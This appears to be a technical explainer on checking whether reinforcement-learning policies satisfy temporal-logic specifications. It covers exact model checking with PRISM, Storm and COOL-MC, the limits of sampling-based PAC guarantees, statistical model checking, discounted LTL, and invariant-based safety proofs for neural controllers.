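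Let n be the number of states. The shortest path from any state to a bottom component has fewer than n steps, because it never repeats a state. Let p be the smallest probability, over all starting states, of following such a path. Since there are finitely many states, p is greater than 0. A run outside the bottom components therefore has probability at least p of entering one within the next n steps. The probability that it is still outside after k blocks of n steps is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows.

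The same argument works inside a bottom component. From each of its states, the run reaches any other within n steps with probability at least some q > 0. The probability of missing a particular state for k consecutive blocks of n steps is at most (1 − q)ᵏ, so the run visits that state again with probability 1. The same reasoning applies after each visit, so the run visits the state infinitely often with probability 1.

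A run is therefore accepted with probability 1 if it enters a component with an accepting state, and with probability 0 if it enters any other component. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023) prove this as a lemma in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* and build their learning method on it.

### A ring and a trap

Suppose a patrol robot starts in a doorway. At each step it enters a ring of corridors with probability 0.90, falls into a trap with probability 0.02, and stays in the doorway with probability 0.08. Once in the ring, the robot goes round it forever and passes an accepting state on every lap. The trap contains no accepting state.

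The ring and the trap are the two bottom components, and only the ring is marked. The doorway's value x satisfies

x = 0.90 · 1 + 0.02 · 0 + 0.08 · x,

so x = 0.90/0.92 ≈ 0.978.

This equation does not include the length of the ring. The satisfaction probability is 0.978 whether a lap takes 4 steps or 400, even though a test of 1,000 steps records an average of about 244 accepting visits with the shorter lap and about 2 with the longer one. The probability would also stay the same if the robot paused for a random time in each corridor, as long as it always had some chance of moving on.

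Shao and Kwiatkowska use a similar example, a grid in which the robot must satisfy FG a ∧ G ¬c. From the start, the robot can go up into a row of nine cells labelled a, followed by an unlabelled dead end. It can also go down to a gate, which sends it right with probability 0.8 and into a cell labelled c with probability 0.2. A corridor to the right of the gate leads to a final cell labelled a, where the robot can stay.

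Going up satisfies the specification with probability 0, because the only bottom component it leads to is the dead end, while going down satisfies it with probability 0.8. The robot that goes up is in a cell labelled a from step 1 to step 9, but the one that goes down reaches such a cell at step 10 at the earliest. After 20 steps, the first robot has spent 9 steps in these cells and the second has spent 8.8 on average, so a 20-step test that counts these steps would still rank the policy that always fails higher.

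### Scoring learned policies with PRISM

Shao and Kwiatkowska used this calculation to compare learning algorithms. The algorithms receive only sampled transitions, but Shao and Kwiatkowska wrote the environment and know its probabilities. Every 10,000 training steps, their code writes the current policy and the environment as a Markov chain in the language of PRISM, a program that computes probabilities of temporal properties. PRISM then returns the probability that the policy satisfies the specification.

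They tested three environments:

| Environment | Specification | Steps per training run |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic gate | FG a ∧ G ¬c | up to 4 million |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 cells | (GF a ∨ GF b) ∧ G ¬h | up to 1.2 million |
| Office with icy patches | patrol a and b, or visit l and patrol t and w; never hit o | up to 6 million |

On the frozen lake, the robot moves in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/3. The labels a and b mark camps, and h marks holes in the ice.

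Their method modifies Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each state and action. The method counts the accepting visits in a run and rewards later ones more, so that a few easy early visits don't skew the learning. It also uses each observed move to update the values for every automaton state, not only the current one. They compared it with three earlier methods, by Bozkurt, Hahn, Hasanbeig and their colleagues, and trained each method 100 times per environment.

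On the frozen lake, the version with both changes reached the best possible probability after about 150,000 steps, while the three earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. It also learned fastest in the other two environments. Hasanbeig and colleagues' method didn't converge on the gate task. Shao and Kwiatkowska attribute this to the method's lack of an optimality guarantee.

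PRISM's scores also showed when training parameters were badly chosen. On the gate task, raising the maximum reward from 0.1 to 0.5 or lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 stopped the learner from finding the best policy. Earlier papers had evaluated such choices by the learned values or the reward collected, measures that can rank a worse policy above a better one.

The published curves average over 100 trained policies, but each policy's score has no sampling error, so the spread around each curve comes from differences between training runs.

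Shao reports the same experiments in a thesis and states that the theory requires finitely many states and actions. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hau and Abate (2026) don't use exact scoring even where the environment would allow it. They test the task GF g₁ ∧ GF g₂ on a slippery grid of 100 cells and report mean counts of accepting visits, 4.54 for their method and 3.94 for the baseline. They also report 100% satisfaction on a Cart-Pole task that includes GF g₁, which no finite run can confirm.

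Evaluating a fixed table of learned actions on that grid would require solving only a few hundred equations. Hau and Abate's own method is harder to evaluate because it plans with random simulations and updates a belief about the environment. That belief affects its actions, so the chain's states would have to include it.

### Building only the states a neural policy can reach

Writing out the whole MDP is often impossible, but a fixed policy may visit only a small part of it. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that builds only this part. Starting from the initial state, the tool uses the neural network to choose an action and adds the states to which that action can lead. It repeats this for each new state until none are left, then passes the finished chain to Storm, a program similar to PRISM.

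The tool needs only the network's output in each reachable state and never analyses the weights, so it works with any architecture. A larger network only makes each query slower.

The results below come from a laptop with 8 GB of memory. In Taxi, the policy must deliver passengers before the taxi's fuel runs out, and in Collision it must avoid two moving obstacles on a grid.

| Environment | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Time to build | Time to check |
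|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 5 s | under 1 s |
| Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 8,193 | 175 s | under 1 s |
| James Bond | 172,032 | 159,744 | 1,997 s | under 1 s |
| Collision, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| Collision, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| Collision, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 s | failed |

The Taxi policy reaches only 3% of the states. The Collision policy reaches almost all of its states, but fixing the policy still cuts the number of transitions on the 10 × 10 grid from 119 million to 29 million. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but could check the Markov chain that results from fixing the policy. Most of the time goes into building this chain, which requires querying the network for every state.

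An exact result can still cover only a limited number of steps. Gross and colleagues' figures for James Bond and Crazy Climber are probabilities of an event occurring within 15 steps. For Collision, they report the average time to a collision, about 471 steps on the 10 × 10 grid. Because this average is finite, the policy eventually collides, and so violates G ¬collision, with probability 1.

The 2022 tool handled policies that sample their actions by always taking the most likely one. Gross and Spieker instead include every action that has a positive probability and weight it by the averaging formula in step 1. The change can reverse the result:

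| Environment and property | Most likely action only | All actions with their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, ever reach the goal | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
| Crazy Climber, ever collide | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |
| Avoidance, collide within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |

In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. If the policy always takes its most likely action, it never collides, but if it samples its actions, it collides with probability 1. This is likely because the network gives bad actions a small probability, and over an infinite run even a rare mistake eventually happens. Both results are correct, but they are for different policies, so the tester has to check the one that will actually run.

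Later papers apply the same construction to other kinds of policy. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for language models that choose actions. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses it for small networks whose weights a language model writes directly as numbers. In all 18 runs across three environments, the first network the language model wrote already had the best possible probability of satisfying its requirement.

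A separate test in the same paper shows why matching good actions is a poor substitute for computing the exact probability. The language model edited one network to agree more closely with a dataset of optimal actions. The edited network matched 98.4% of them but no longer met a requirement on fuel reserves. Storm detected the failure, and one more round of edits guided by Storm's result fixed it.

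Gross writes that if the network picks an action that isn't available in the current state, COOL-MC takes the first available action in alphabetical order. The checked policy is therefore the network together with this rule, and the result may not hold for a system that handles unavailable actions differently.

Gross and colleagues check whether a run reaches a set of states, sometimes while avoiding another set, but they don't check recurrence or persistence. The Markov chains they build would also work for those two properties if each chain were combined with an automaton and the product analysed for bottom strongly connected components.

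### Too many states, or infinitely many

The number of states grows quickly with the number of moving objects. In Collision, the agent and two obstacles can each be in any of the 100 cells of a 10 × 10 grid, which gives 100³ = 1 million combinations. A third obstacle would raise this to 100 million, and an automaton with five states could multiply that total by five.

Memory in the policy also adds states, because the chain's states must include it. This works for a small finite memory, but a recurrent neural network carries a list of real numbers from step to step and may never return to the same values.

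The argument about bottom components fails when there are infinitely many states. Suppose a robot walks along an endless corridor with a wall at position 0. At each step it moves away from the wall with probability 0.6 and back with probability 0.4, except that at the wall it stays put instead of moving back. Every position can be reached from every other, and the robot can't leave the corridor, so the whole corridor looks like one bottom component. But the robot drifts away and visits position 0 only finitely often. If position 0 is the only accepting state, the satisfaction probability is 0, whereas the argument would give 1.

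Robots with real-valued positions and velocities also have infinitely many states. Shao calls guarantees for learning LTL tasks in such spaces an open problem. Dividing the space into cells makes the model finite, but the answer applies to the original system only if the error this introduces is bounded. For a fixed policy, certificates can prove some claims about continuous random systems without dividing the space.

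### Exact for the model

Even on a small chain, "exact" usually means exact up to numerical error, because solvers often improve an estimate step by step. Suppose the patrol robot stays in the doorway with probability 0.999999, enters the ring with probability 0.0000009, and enters the trap with probability 0.0000001. The correct value of x is 0.9. A simple solver starts with x = 0 and repeatedly applies the equation for x. Its first update changes x by only 0.0000009, so a solver that stops when the change is below one in a million would return almost 0. Even after 100,000 updates, x would be about 0.086. A solver can avoid this by computing one sequence of estimates from below and another from above, and stopping when the two nearly meet.

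Errors in the model are harder to detect. Some have small effects. If the probabilities of entering the ring and the trap are really 0.89 and 0.03, the answer falls from 0.978 to 0.967. But if the model omits a one-in-a-million chance per lap of slipping from the ring into the trap, the ring is not actually a bottom component, and the true satisfaction probability is 0. The robot would complete about a million laps on average before slipping, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the missing transition. Inferring bottom components from samples has the same problem.

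The formula can be wrong as well. Shao and Kwiatkowska print the office task as

(GF a ∧ GF b) ∨ (F l ∧ X(GF t ∧ GF w)) ∧ G ¬o.

By the usual convention, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so G ¬o applies only to the second option. A robot that patrols a and b but hits obstacles would satisfy the formula, although the task description forbids hitting obstacles in either case. A model checker computes the probability of the formula exactly as it is given, so the formula in the code needs brackets around the two options.

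Users need separate evidence that the model matches the environment where the policy will run. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) computes survival probabilities under learned treatment policies, but these describe patients in the model. Even when the policy runs only in software, the model and the environment can differ. COOL-MC can train a policy in one simulator and check it on a separately written model, and Gross and colleagues state that the tool assumes no formal relation between them. The user has to establish that states, actions and transitions mean the same thing in both.

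## Can sampling alone establish satisfaction in an unknown environment?

Calculating the satisfaction probability exactly requires every transition probability, but a tester with only a simulator or a robot gets samples instead. Samples can give good estimates of the transition probabilities, but for most LTL formulas a tiny error in one estimate can change the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0. Yang and colleagues used this sensitivity to prove that no finite number of samples is enough in general. A tester can get around this result only by knowing more about the environment or changing the specification.

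### What the theorem rules out

Yang and colleagues apply the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning criterion to learning algorithms. For any user-chosen ε and δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best achievable, with probability at least 1 − δ. It must do this in every finite MDP, and the number of transitions it samples, N, may grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. N can therefore depend on the size of the environment but not on its transition probabilities.

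Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula has such an algorithm exactly when it is finitary, meaning that the first H steps of an execution, for some fixed H, always determine whether the formula is satisfied. This excludes F a, G a, GF a, FG a and reach-avoid. The result holds even if the algorithm can sample transitions from any state without first having to reach it.

### Two environments that look the same

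The proof uses two environments with the same three states, g, h and q, and the same two actions. The agent starts in g and has to satisfy F h.

- In the first environment, action a₁ moves the agent from g to h with probability p, and action a₂ moves it from g to q with probability p.
- In the second environment, a₁ leads to q and a₂ leads to h, again with probability p.

Otherwise the agent stays in g, and it can never leave h or q. Always choosing a₁ succeeds with probability 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second.

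Suppose the algorithm never sees the agent leave g. Its data are the same in both environments, so it has no basis for preferring one action. Whatever policy it returns, the agent leaves g with probability p at each step and eventually ends up in h or q. Switching environments swaps these two outcomes, so the policy's two success probabilities add up to 1. The best achievable probability is 1 in both environments, so if ε is below 0.5, the policy can be near-optimal in at most one.

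The chance that N samples show no exit from g is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. When that happens, the algorithm fails with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two environments. Keeping the total failure probability at or below δ therefore requires ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this bound is 230 samples if p is 0.01 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The environments have three states and two actions whatever the value of p, so no polynomial in the permitted quantities can exceed the bound for every p.

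The same pair works for other formulas once the states have suitable labels. If a holds in g and h but not in q, a run that reaches h satisfies both GF a and FG a, and a run that reaches q violates both. Learning either formula is therefore as hard as learning F h.

Yang and colleagues extend this to every non-finitary formula, sometimes replacing g, h or q with a chain of states. Each such formula has a pattern that gives one verdict if it repeats forever, but after any finite number of repetitions, a different continuation can reverse that verdict. For GF a, the pattern is "a at every step". The formula is true if the pattern continues forever, but false if a permanently stops holding, even after a million repetitions.

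Rare transitions matter much less for a finitary formula, which is decided within a fixed number of steps, H. If H is 100, a transition with a one-in-a-million chance per step changes the satisfaction probability by at most about 0.0001, so a learner can miss it with little effect on the result.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms on F h, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms needed more samples to have a 90% chance of returning a policy within 0.1 of the best.

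The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every environment after a number of samples fixed in advance. It does not imply that learned policies are usually bad. On Shao and Kwiatkowska's frozen lake, for example, where every slip has probability 1/3, a learner found the best policy quickly.

### Testing one fixed policy

A tester with a finished policy has nothing left to learn but runs into the same difficulty. Suppose the policy has brought the system into a good set of states. In one environment, the system stays there forever. In the other, it leaks into a trap with probability one in a million at each step. The probability of FG good is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. Yet 500,000 steps in the leaking environment show no leak with probability

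(1 − 10⁻⁶)^500,000 ≈ 0.61.

No rule that turns the test data into a verdict of "stays" or "leaks" can be reliable in both environments, because a test without a leak produces the same data in each. A rule that answers "stays" after such a test is wrong in 61% of tests in the leaking environment, while one that answers "leaks" is always wrong in the environment that doesn't leak. Even a rule that picks its verdict at random is wrong at least 38% of the time in one of the two.

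A longer test would expose this leak but not a leak of one in a billion, and any leak above 0 makes the persistence probability 0. After a clean test, a confidence interval for this probability valid in every environment would therefore have to run from 0 to 1.

### Ruling out unseen exits

A lower limit on transition probabilities removes the ambiguity. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the tester knows a lower limit p_min > 0 on the probability of every possible transition. Statistical model checking estimates the probability of a property from simulated runs, and p_min lets the tester decide when a run is long enough.

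The tester records the observed transitions as a graph and looks for a candidate, which is a set of states that appears to be a bottom component in this graph. If the candidate is not a real bottom component, at least one of its states has an exit that the run has not yet taken. On each visit to that state, the run would take the exit with probability at least p_min, so the chance of missing it on k visits is at most (1 − p_min)ᵏ. If p_min is 0.01, 299 visits to each state in the candidate reduce this chance to below 5%.

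A run may pass through many false candidates before it reaches a real bottom component, and each one is another opportunity for error. Daca and colleagues therefore make the test stricter each time. The i-th candidate passes only after

kᵢ = (i + log₂(1/δ)) / log₂(1/(1 − p_min))

visits to each of its states. The errors for successive candidates are then at most δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, which add up to δ. With p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first candidate needs 368 visits per state and each later one needs about 69 more. Visits count only once the set has become a candidate, because the earlier ones helped to select it.

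For an LTL formula, the tester runs the same test on the product of the environment and a deterministic automaton. When a candidate passes, the tester checks the candidate against the automaton's acceptance rule and ends the run. The expected share of accepted runs differs from the satisfaction probability by at most δ. If δ is 0.001 and all 500 runs in a test are accepted, the 95% lower confidence bound on the satisfaction probability is about 99.3%. The bound covers infinite runs and applies to GF blue and FG green as well as F blue.

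The time this takes depends less on the number of states than on how quickly runs reach a bottom component and cover it. Daca and colleagues' statistical method took 31 seconds to check a reachability property on a protocol model with about 1.7 quadrillion states, whose only bottom component is a single state. A standard numerical model checker timed out on the same model. But on an artificial chain of 39 states, the numerical checker took 2 seconds and the statistical method timed out.

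*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) extends the approach to environments where the policy is not fixed. The method keeps lower and upper bounds on the best probability of reaching a target. The lower bound treats any transition probability not accounted for by the samples as leading to failure, while the upper bound treats it as leading to success.

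The tester can stop at any time and take the current interval, although Yang and colleagues point out that it may still be too wide to be informative. Ashok and colleagues often got fairly precise results within minutes. An earlier algorithm that also relied on p_min would have had to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before its first update on some chains with only 12 states.

They also consider a tester who knows how many next states each action can lead to. Once the samples have shown all of them, the tester can rule out an unseen exit without p_min.

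### Where a minimum probability comes from

Ashok and colleagues give two realistic sources for p_min. Chemists often know limits on reaction rates, and the code of a program that simulates an environment contains the probabilities it uses.

When a learned policy samples its actions, the smallest transition probability, p_min, may depend on the policy's action probabilities as well as the environment's. Suppose no transition in the environment has a probability below 0.01, but the network gives a disastrous action a probability of one in a billion. The correct p_min is then 10⁻¹¹, and ruling out an exit with 95% confidence takes about 300 billion visits to each state. A tester who used 0.01 would stop after 299 visits and could easily miss the fault that made Gross and Spieker's Crazy Climber policy collide with probability 1.

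An engineer can fix this by changing the policy so that every action it takes has a probability of at least 0.01. The smallest possible transition probability is then 0.0001, and about 30,000 visits to each state are enough, though the result applies only to the changed policy.

The method also needs states that repeat exactly, so it does not work directly for a robot with real-valued positions and velocities.

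### Knowing how long runs take to settle

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, base their guarantee on the ε-recurrence time T. For a fixed policy, T is the smallest number of steps in which a run visits every state of some bottom component twice with probability at least 1 − ε.

A tester who knows T can run the policy repeatedly for T steps and build a graph of the transitions seen in each run. The bottom component of this graph determines whether the run counts as a success. With at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs, the share of successes is within 2ε of the satisfaction probability, with confidence 1 − δ. One ε allows for runs that have not settled by step T, and the other for sampling error. For ε = δ = 0.05, 738 runs are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

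Visiting each state twice is not quite enough. A run through the states x, y, x, y, z, z has visited all three twice, but its graph has no edge from z to another state. A tester would conclude that z alone is the bottom component, even if z can lead back to x. T must therefore be long enough for the run to visit every state in the component and then visit them all again.

If T is unknown, a tester who knows p_min and the number of states |S| can use the upper limit

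T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

This limit can be far too high to use. Perez and colleagues tested a task in which an agent on a slippery grid must keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product has 12 states, and its recurrence time for ε = 0.05 is 19 steps under the slowest policy. With a smallest transition probability of 0.2, the formula gives a limit of about 22 billion steps.

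They also present a learning algorithm that uses T. It treats any action it has not yet sampled often enough as if it led to success, so the current best policy explores those actions. The final policy is within 6ε of the best achievable with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps required grows roughly as |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, where |A| is the number of actions.

On the grid, with δ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state. The program finished in about 40 minutes, and every observed run produced an optimal policy. Since ε was 0.05, the theorem guaranteed only a policy within 0.3 of the best.

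### Knowing how long success takes

For reachability, knowing how long successful runs take on average is enough to get a guarantee from sampling. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, obtain a PAC guarantee from the expected conditional distance L, the average number of steps to the target among runs that reach it. At most a fraction L/H of the successful runs can take longer than H steps, because otherwise their average would exceed L, so a test of H steps misses few successes when H is much larger than L.

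Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, use a horizon of

H = 2(L + 1)/ε,

at which stopping early changes the reachability probability by at most ε/2. If L is 100 and ε is 0.05, a test of 4,040 steps underestimates the probability by at most 0.025, apart from sampling error. Asadi and colleagues use the horizon to extend the guarantee to games between two players with opposite goals.

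The observed average is not a safe substitute for L. Suppose half of the runs reach the target at step 10, and the other half enter a waiting room where they have a one-in-a-million chance per step of moving to the target. A 1,000-step test would almost always show an average of about 10 steps and a success rate of about 0.5, although the true average is about 500,000 steps and the true success probability is 1.

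For recurrence and persistence, the tester also has to know which states the run must reach. As the exact calculation showed, these are the states of a bottom component that satisfies the formula. L limits how long the run takes to get there, but the tester cannot tell from L whether a set of states has an exit.

### Changing the specification

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) avoids assumptions about the environment by weakening the formula. Discounted LTL gives each trace a score between 0 and 1. The discounted version of G a has the value 1 if the condition a never fails, and 1 − λⁿ if it first fails at step n, where λ is a discount factor below 1.

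With a discount factor of λ = 0.99, the good set that never leaks has a value of 1, and the one with the one-in-a-million leak has an expected value of about 0.9999. A learner no longer has to tell them apart, because choosing the wrong one lowers the expected value by only about 0.0001. Alur and colleagues show that a PAC algorithm exists for every discounted formula, even when the transition probabilities are unknown.

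The guarantee covers only the score, not satisfaction of the original formula. The discounted version of FG a gives a higher score when a holds over a longer block of steps and when that block starts earlier in the run. With λ = 0.99 for both operators, a robot that stays in green for the first 1,000 steps, then leaves and never returns, scores 0.99996, although it violates FG green.

Discounting can also complicate the policy. If a formula uses more than one discount factor, the best policy may need unlimited memory.

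A fixed time limit also makes learning possible, but it changes the meaning of the formulas even more. In a common version of LTL for finite traces, GF a and FG a both mean that a holds at the last step.

### Which assumptions can be checked?

| Assumption or change | What it allows | How a tester could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible transition has probability at least p_min | Identifying bottom components with total error at most δ per run, after kᵢ visits to each state | Read the simulator's code and limit the policy's action probabilities |
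| Runs settle within T steps, except with probability ε | Estimating the satisfaction probability to within 2ε | Analyse the model, or use the limit based on p_min and the number of states |
| Successful runs take L steps on average | Testing reachability for 2(L + 1)/ε steps, with an error of at most ε/2 from stopping early | Show that success is impossible after a certain time, for example because the battery is empty |
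| The specification is discounted | PAC learning with no knowledge of the probabilities | Nothing to check, but the original formula remains unsettled |

Samples can disprove any of the three assumptions about the environment. For example, a tester may find a transition clearly rarer than p_min, or many runs that settle only after T steps. But samples cannot confirm the assumptions in every environment, because a rare enough leak may not appear in the data.

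In the environment with the one-in-a-million leak, p_min is at most 10⁻⁶ and the recurrence time T for ε = 0.05 is about 3 million steps. A tester who assumes that p_min is 0.01, or that T is 1,000, has ruled out the leak before the test begins. The report should therefore state the assumption and its source alongside the resulting probability.

### Right in the limit, but with no time to stop

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know p_min by guessing it repeatedly. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that p_min is at least 1/2ᵏ and runs enough simulations to find a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ.

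The early guesses may be too high, but after some stage they are all low enough for the PAC guarantee to hold. The permitted error also eventually falls below the gap between the best policy and the next best, which is positive because there are finitely many policies that choose one fixed action in each state. From then on, any policy within the permitted error is exactly optimal.

Each stage can still fail by chance, but the failure probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, so after some stage the algorithm returns only optimal policies.

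This is stronger than the 2024 result of Le and colleagues, which shows only that the policies' satisfaction probabilities approach the best value. Palasamudram and colleagues also relate the decisive stage to properties of the environment, including the gap between policies.

In the worst case, that stage can come very late. For an environment with 12 states, 4 actions and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/5, the lower bound on the gap is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁴, and the permitted error doesn't fall below that bound until stage 343.

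The algorithm did much better on nine standard benchmarks, using an implementation with some practical changes. The learned policy's success rate typically stopped changing at stage 2. This was also true on the Dining Philosophers benchmark, but the algorithm's lower and upper bounds on the best probability only began to converge around stage 16. The researchers could recognise the early policy as optimal because they knew the correct value for the benchmark, which a user in an unknown environment would not know.

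Even an optimal policy almost surely fails on the benchmark Zeroconf, where the best achievable probability is 0.

A tester could use the same staged guesses to evaluate a fixed policy. With probability 1, the verdict on whether the good set leaks would be wrong in only finitely many stages. But a tester who has seen only "stays" so far cannot know whether a later stage will change the verdict to "leaks".

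No stopping rule can eventually end every test and be wrong at most 5% of the time in every environment. Suppose one could. In the environment without a leak, it would return "stays" with probability at least 0.95, so for some N it would do so within N steps with probability at least 0.94. Now consider an otherwise identical environment with a leak so rare that 99% of N-step tests don't show it. Those tests would give the rule the same data as tests without a leak, so it would return "stays" with probability at least 0.93, even though the system almost surely leaks eventually.

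## How can it be proved that a neural controller never leaves a set?

Sampling cannot rule out a sufficiently rare exit from a set, but a proof can if the engineer has a model of how the system moves in one step. The proof shows that one step from any state in the set leads to a state in the same set. By induction, a run that starts in the set never leaves it. This argument works for continuous states and neural controllers, but someone has to find a suitable set and check the one-step condition for infinitely many states.

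### Induction over time

A set I of states proves G ¬unsafe if it meets these conditions:

- I contains every initial state.
- I contains no unsafe state.
- From every state in I, one step under the policy leads to a state in I, whatever the disturbance.

Every run starts in I. If a run is in I at step t, the last condition ensures that it is also in I at step t + 1. The run therefore stays in I at every step and never reaches an unsafe state. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) calls such a set a safe positive invariant and uses this argument for neural policies. Other papers call it an inductive invariant.

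Suppose a system has a single state variable x that changes according to

x′ = 1.2x + u + w,

where u is the controller's action and w is a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. Without control, any offset from 0 grows by 20% per step. The controller u = −0.7x changes the equation to x′ = 0.5x + w. If x is between −c and c, the next state is at most 0.5c + 0.1 from 0, and this is no more than c exactly when c ≥ 0.2. Every interval from −c to c with c of at least 0.2 is therefore invariant. If the system starts within 0.25 of 0 and is unsafe beyond 1, the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 proves that it is safe forever.

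If a neural network replaces the formula for u and its output differs from −0.7x by at most 0.05, the next state is at most 0.5c + 0.15 from 0, so the interval is invariant when c is at least 0.3. The proof needs no other fact about the network. But the 0.05 limit has to hold at every x in the interval, including values that no test covered, so a solver has to establish it.

For a policy that samples its actions, the step condition has to hold for every action the policy can take, however unlikely.

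### A safe set need not be invariant

Suppose the actuator can only produce u between −0.3 and 0.3, and the system is unsafe when x is more than 2 from 0. The system is safe at x = 1.5, but if the disturbance is 0.1 at every step, x moves to 1.6, 1.72, 1.864 and then 2.04, which is unsafe, even if the controller pushes back as hard as it can.

The controller can keep x from increasing only if 1.2x − 0.3 + 0.1 ≤ x, so x must be at most 1. The safe set extends from −2 to 2, but its viability kernel, the largest invariant set inside it, extends only from −1 to 1. Chenevert and colleagues' learned staying values describe such a set, but learning them does not prove that the step condition holds.

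### Safe for 25 steps, unsafe at step 26

A proof can also cover a fixed number of steps, K. The engineer computes every state the system could be in after one step, two steps and so on up to K, and checks that none is unsafe. This doesn't show that the system is safe at step K + 1.

If the system with the weak actuator can start anywhere between −1.01 and 1.01, the worst-case value of x after k steps is 1 + 0.01 × 1.2ᵏ. This is 1.95 at step 25 and 2.14 at step 26, so a proof of safety for 25 steps is correct, but the system can fail at step 26. If it starts within 1.0001 of 0, it is safe for 50 steps and can fail at step 51. Ordinary tests would very rarely find these failures, because the disturbance has to keep pushing in the same direction.

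Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) chose to prove safety over a fixed number of steps in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* because invariance had been extremely hard to establish for any but the simplest systems. Their training method increases the number of steps gradually. In phase k, a verifier computes boxes containing all states reachable after k steps, and training penalises any overlap between these boxes and the unsafe set. The method also keeps earlier regions that came close to failing, so that progress on step k does not undo the proof for previous steps.

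| Task | State variables | Steps proved safe | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Vehicle avoiding moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 |

Each quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so these proofs cover 1 second of planar flight and 0.3 seconds of three-dimensional flight. Wu and colleagues also tested their policies for 500 steps from 10 million sampled starts and found no violation. That test is evidence about a longer period, but the proofs cover only the first 15 to 80 steps.

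The gap between testing and proof is much larger for the lane-following baselines. In tests, all five stayed safe for 500 steps from 99.9% of starting states, but the verifier could prove safety from every starting state for only 7 or 8 steps. Part of the gap comes from real failures and part from boxes that are larger than the sets they enclose. Wu and colleagues' policy closed the gap, but its average reward was 214, against 383 for the best baseline.

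On the harder tasks, a single controller did not have a proof for every starting region. In the three-dimensional quadrotor task, one controller had a 15-step proof for 74.7% of the regions. Wu and colleagues trained more controllers for the rest and selected one based on where the run started.

### Following the reachable states until nothing new appears

One way to prove this is to compute the reachable states step by step until no new ones appear. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, start with a set X₀ that contains the initial states and compute X₁, X₂ and so on, where each set contains every state reachable in one step from the previous set. They stop when some Xₖ lies within the union of X₀ to Xₖ₋₁. One step from any state in that union then leads back into it, so the union is invariant. If it contains no unsafe state, the system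 never reaches one.

The exact reachable sets may never stop growing. In the first example, with x′ = 0.5x + w, suppose the system starts between −0.1 and 0.1. The reachable intervals extend to 0.15, 0.175, 0.1875 and so on. They all lie within 0.2 of 0, but each is larger than the last, so the computation runs forever. If the engineer rounds each interval outward to a multiple of 0.05, the intervals extend to 0.15, 0.2 and 0.2, and the computation stops with a proof that the state stays within 0.2 of 0. The computation also stops if the engineer rounds outward to a multiple of 0.5, but the interval then extends to 0.5, so it would fail to prove safety if the unsafe region began at 0.4.

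A method can also fail to prove that the controller stays in the set if it ignores how the action depends on the state. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, the term 1.2x is between −0.6 and 0.6 and u is between −0.35 and 0.35. Adding these ranges as if x and u were independent puts the next state between −1.05 and 1.05, though it is really between −0.35 and 0.35. After another step, the computed range extends past 2. Bacci and colleagues found that an alternative method based on range analysis failed on all of their benchmarks.

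Their own method keeps the connection between state and action. For every action, every piece of the system's dynamics and every current set, it solves a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables record which neurons are on. Fixing them makes the network a linear function, and the solver can find how far the next states extend in a chosen direction. The results give the faces of a polyhedron that contains all the next states.

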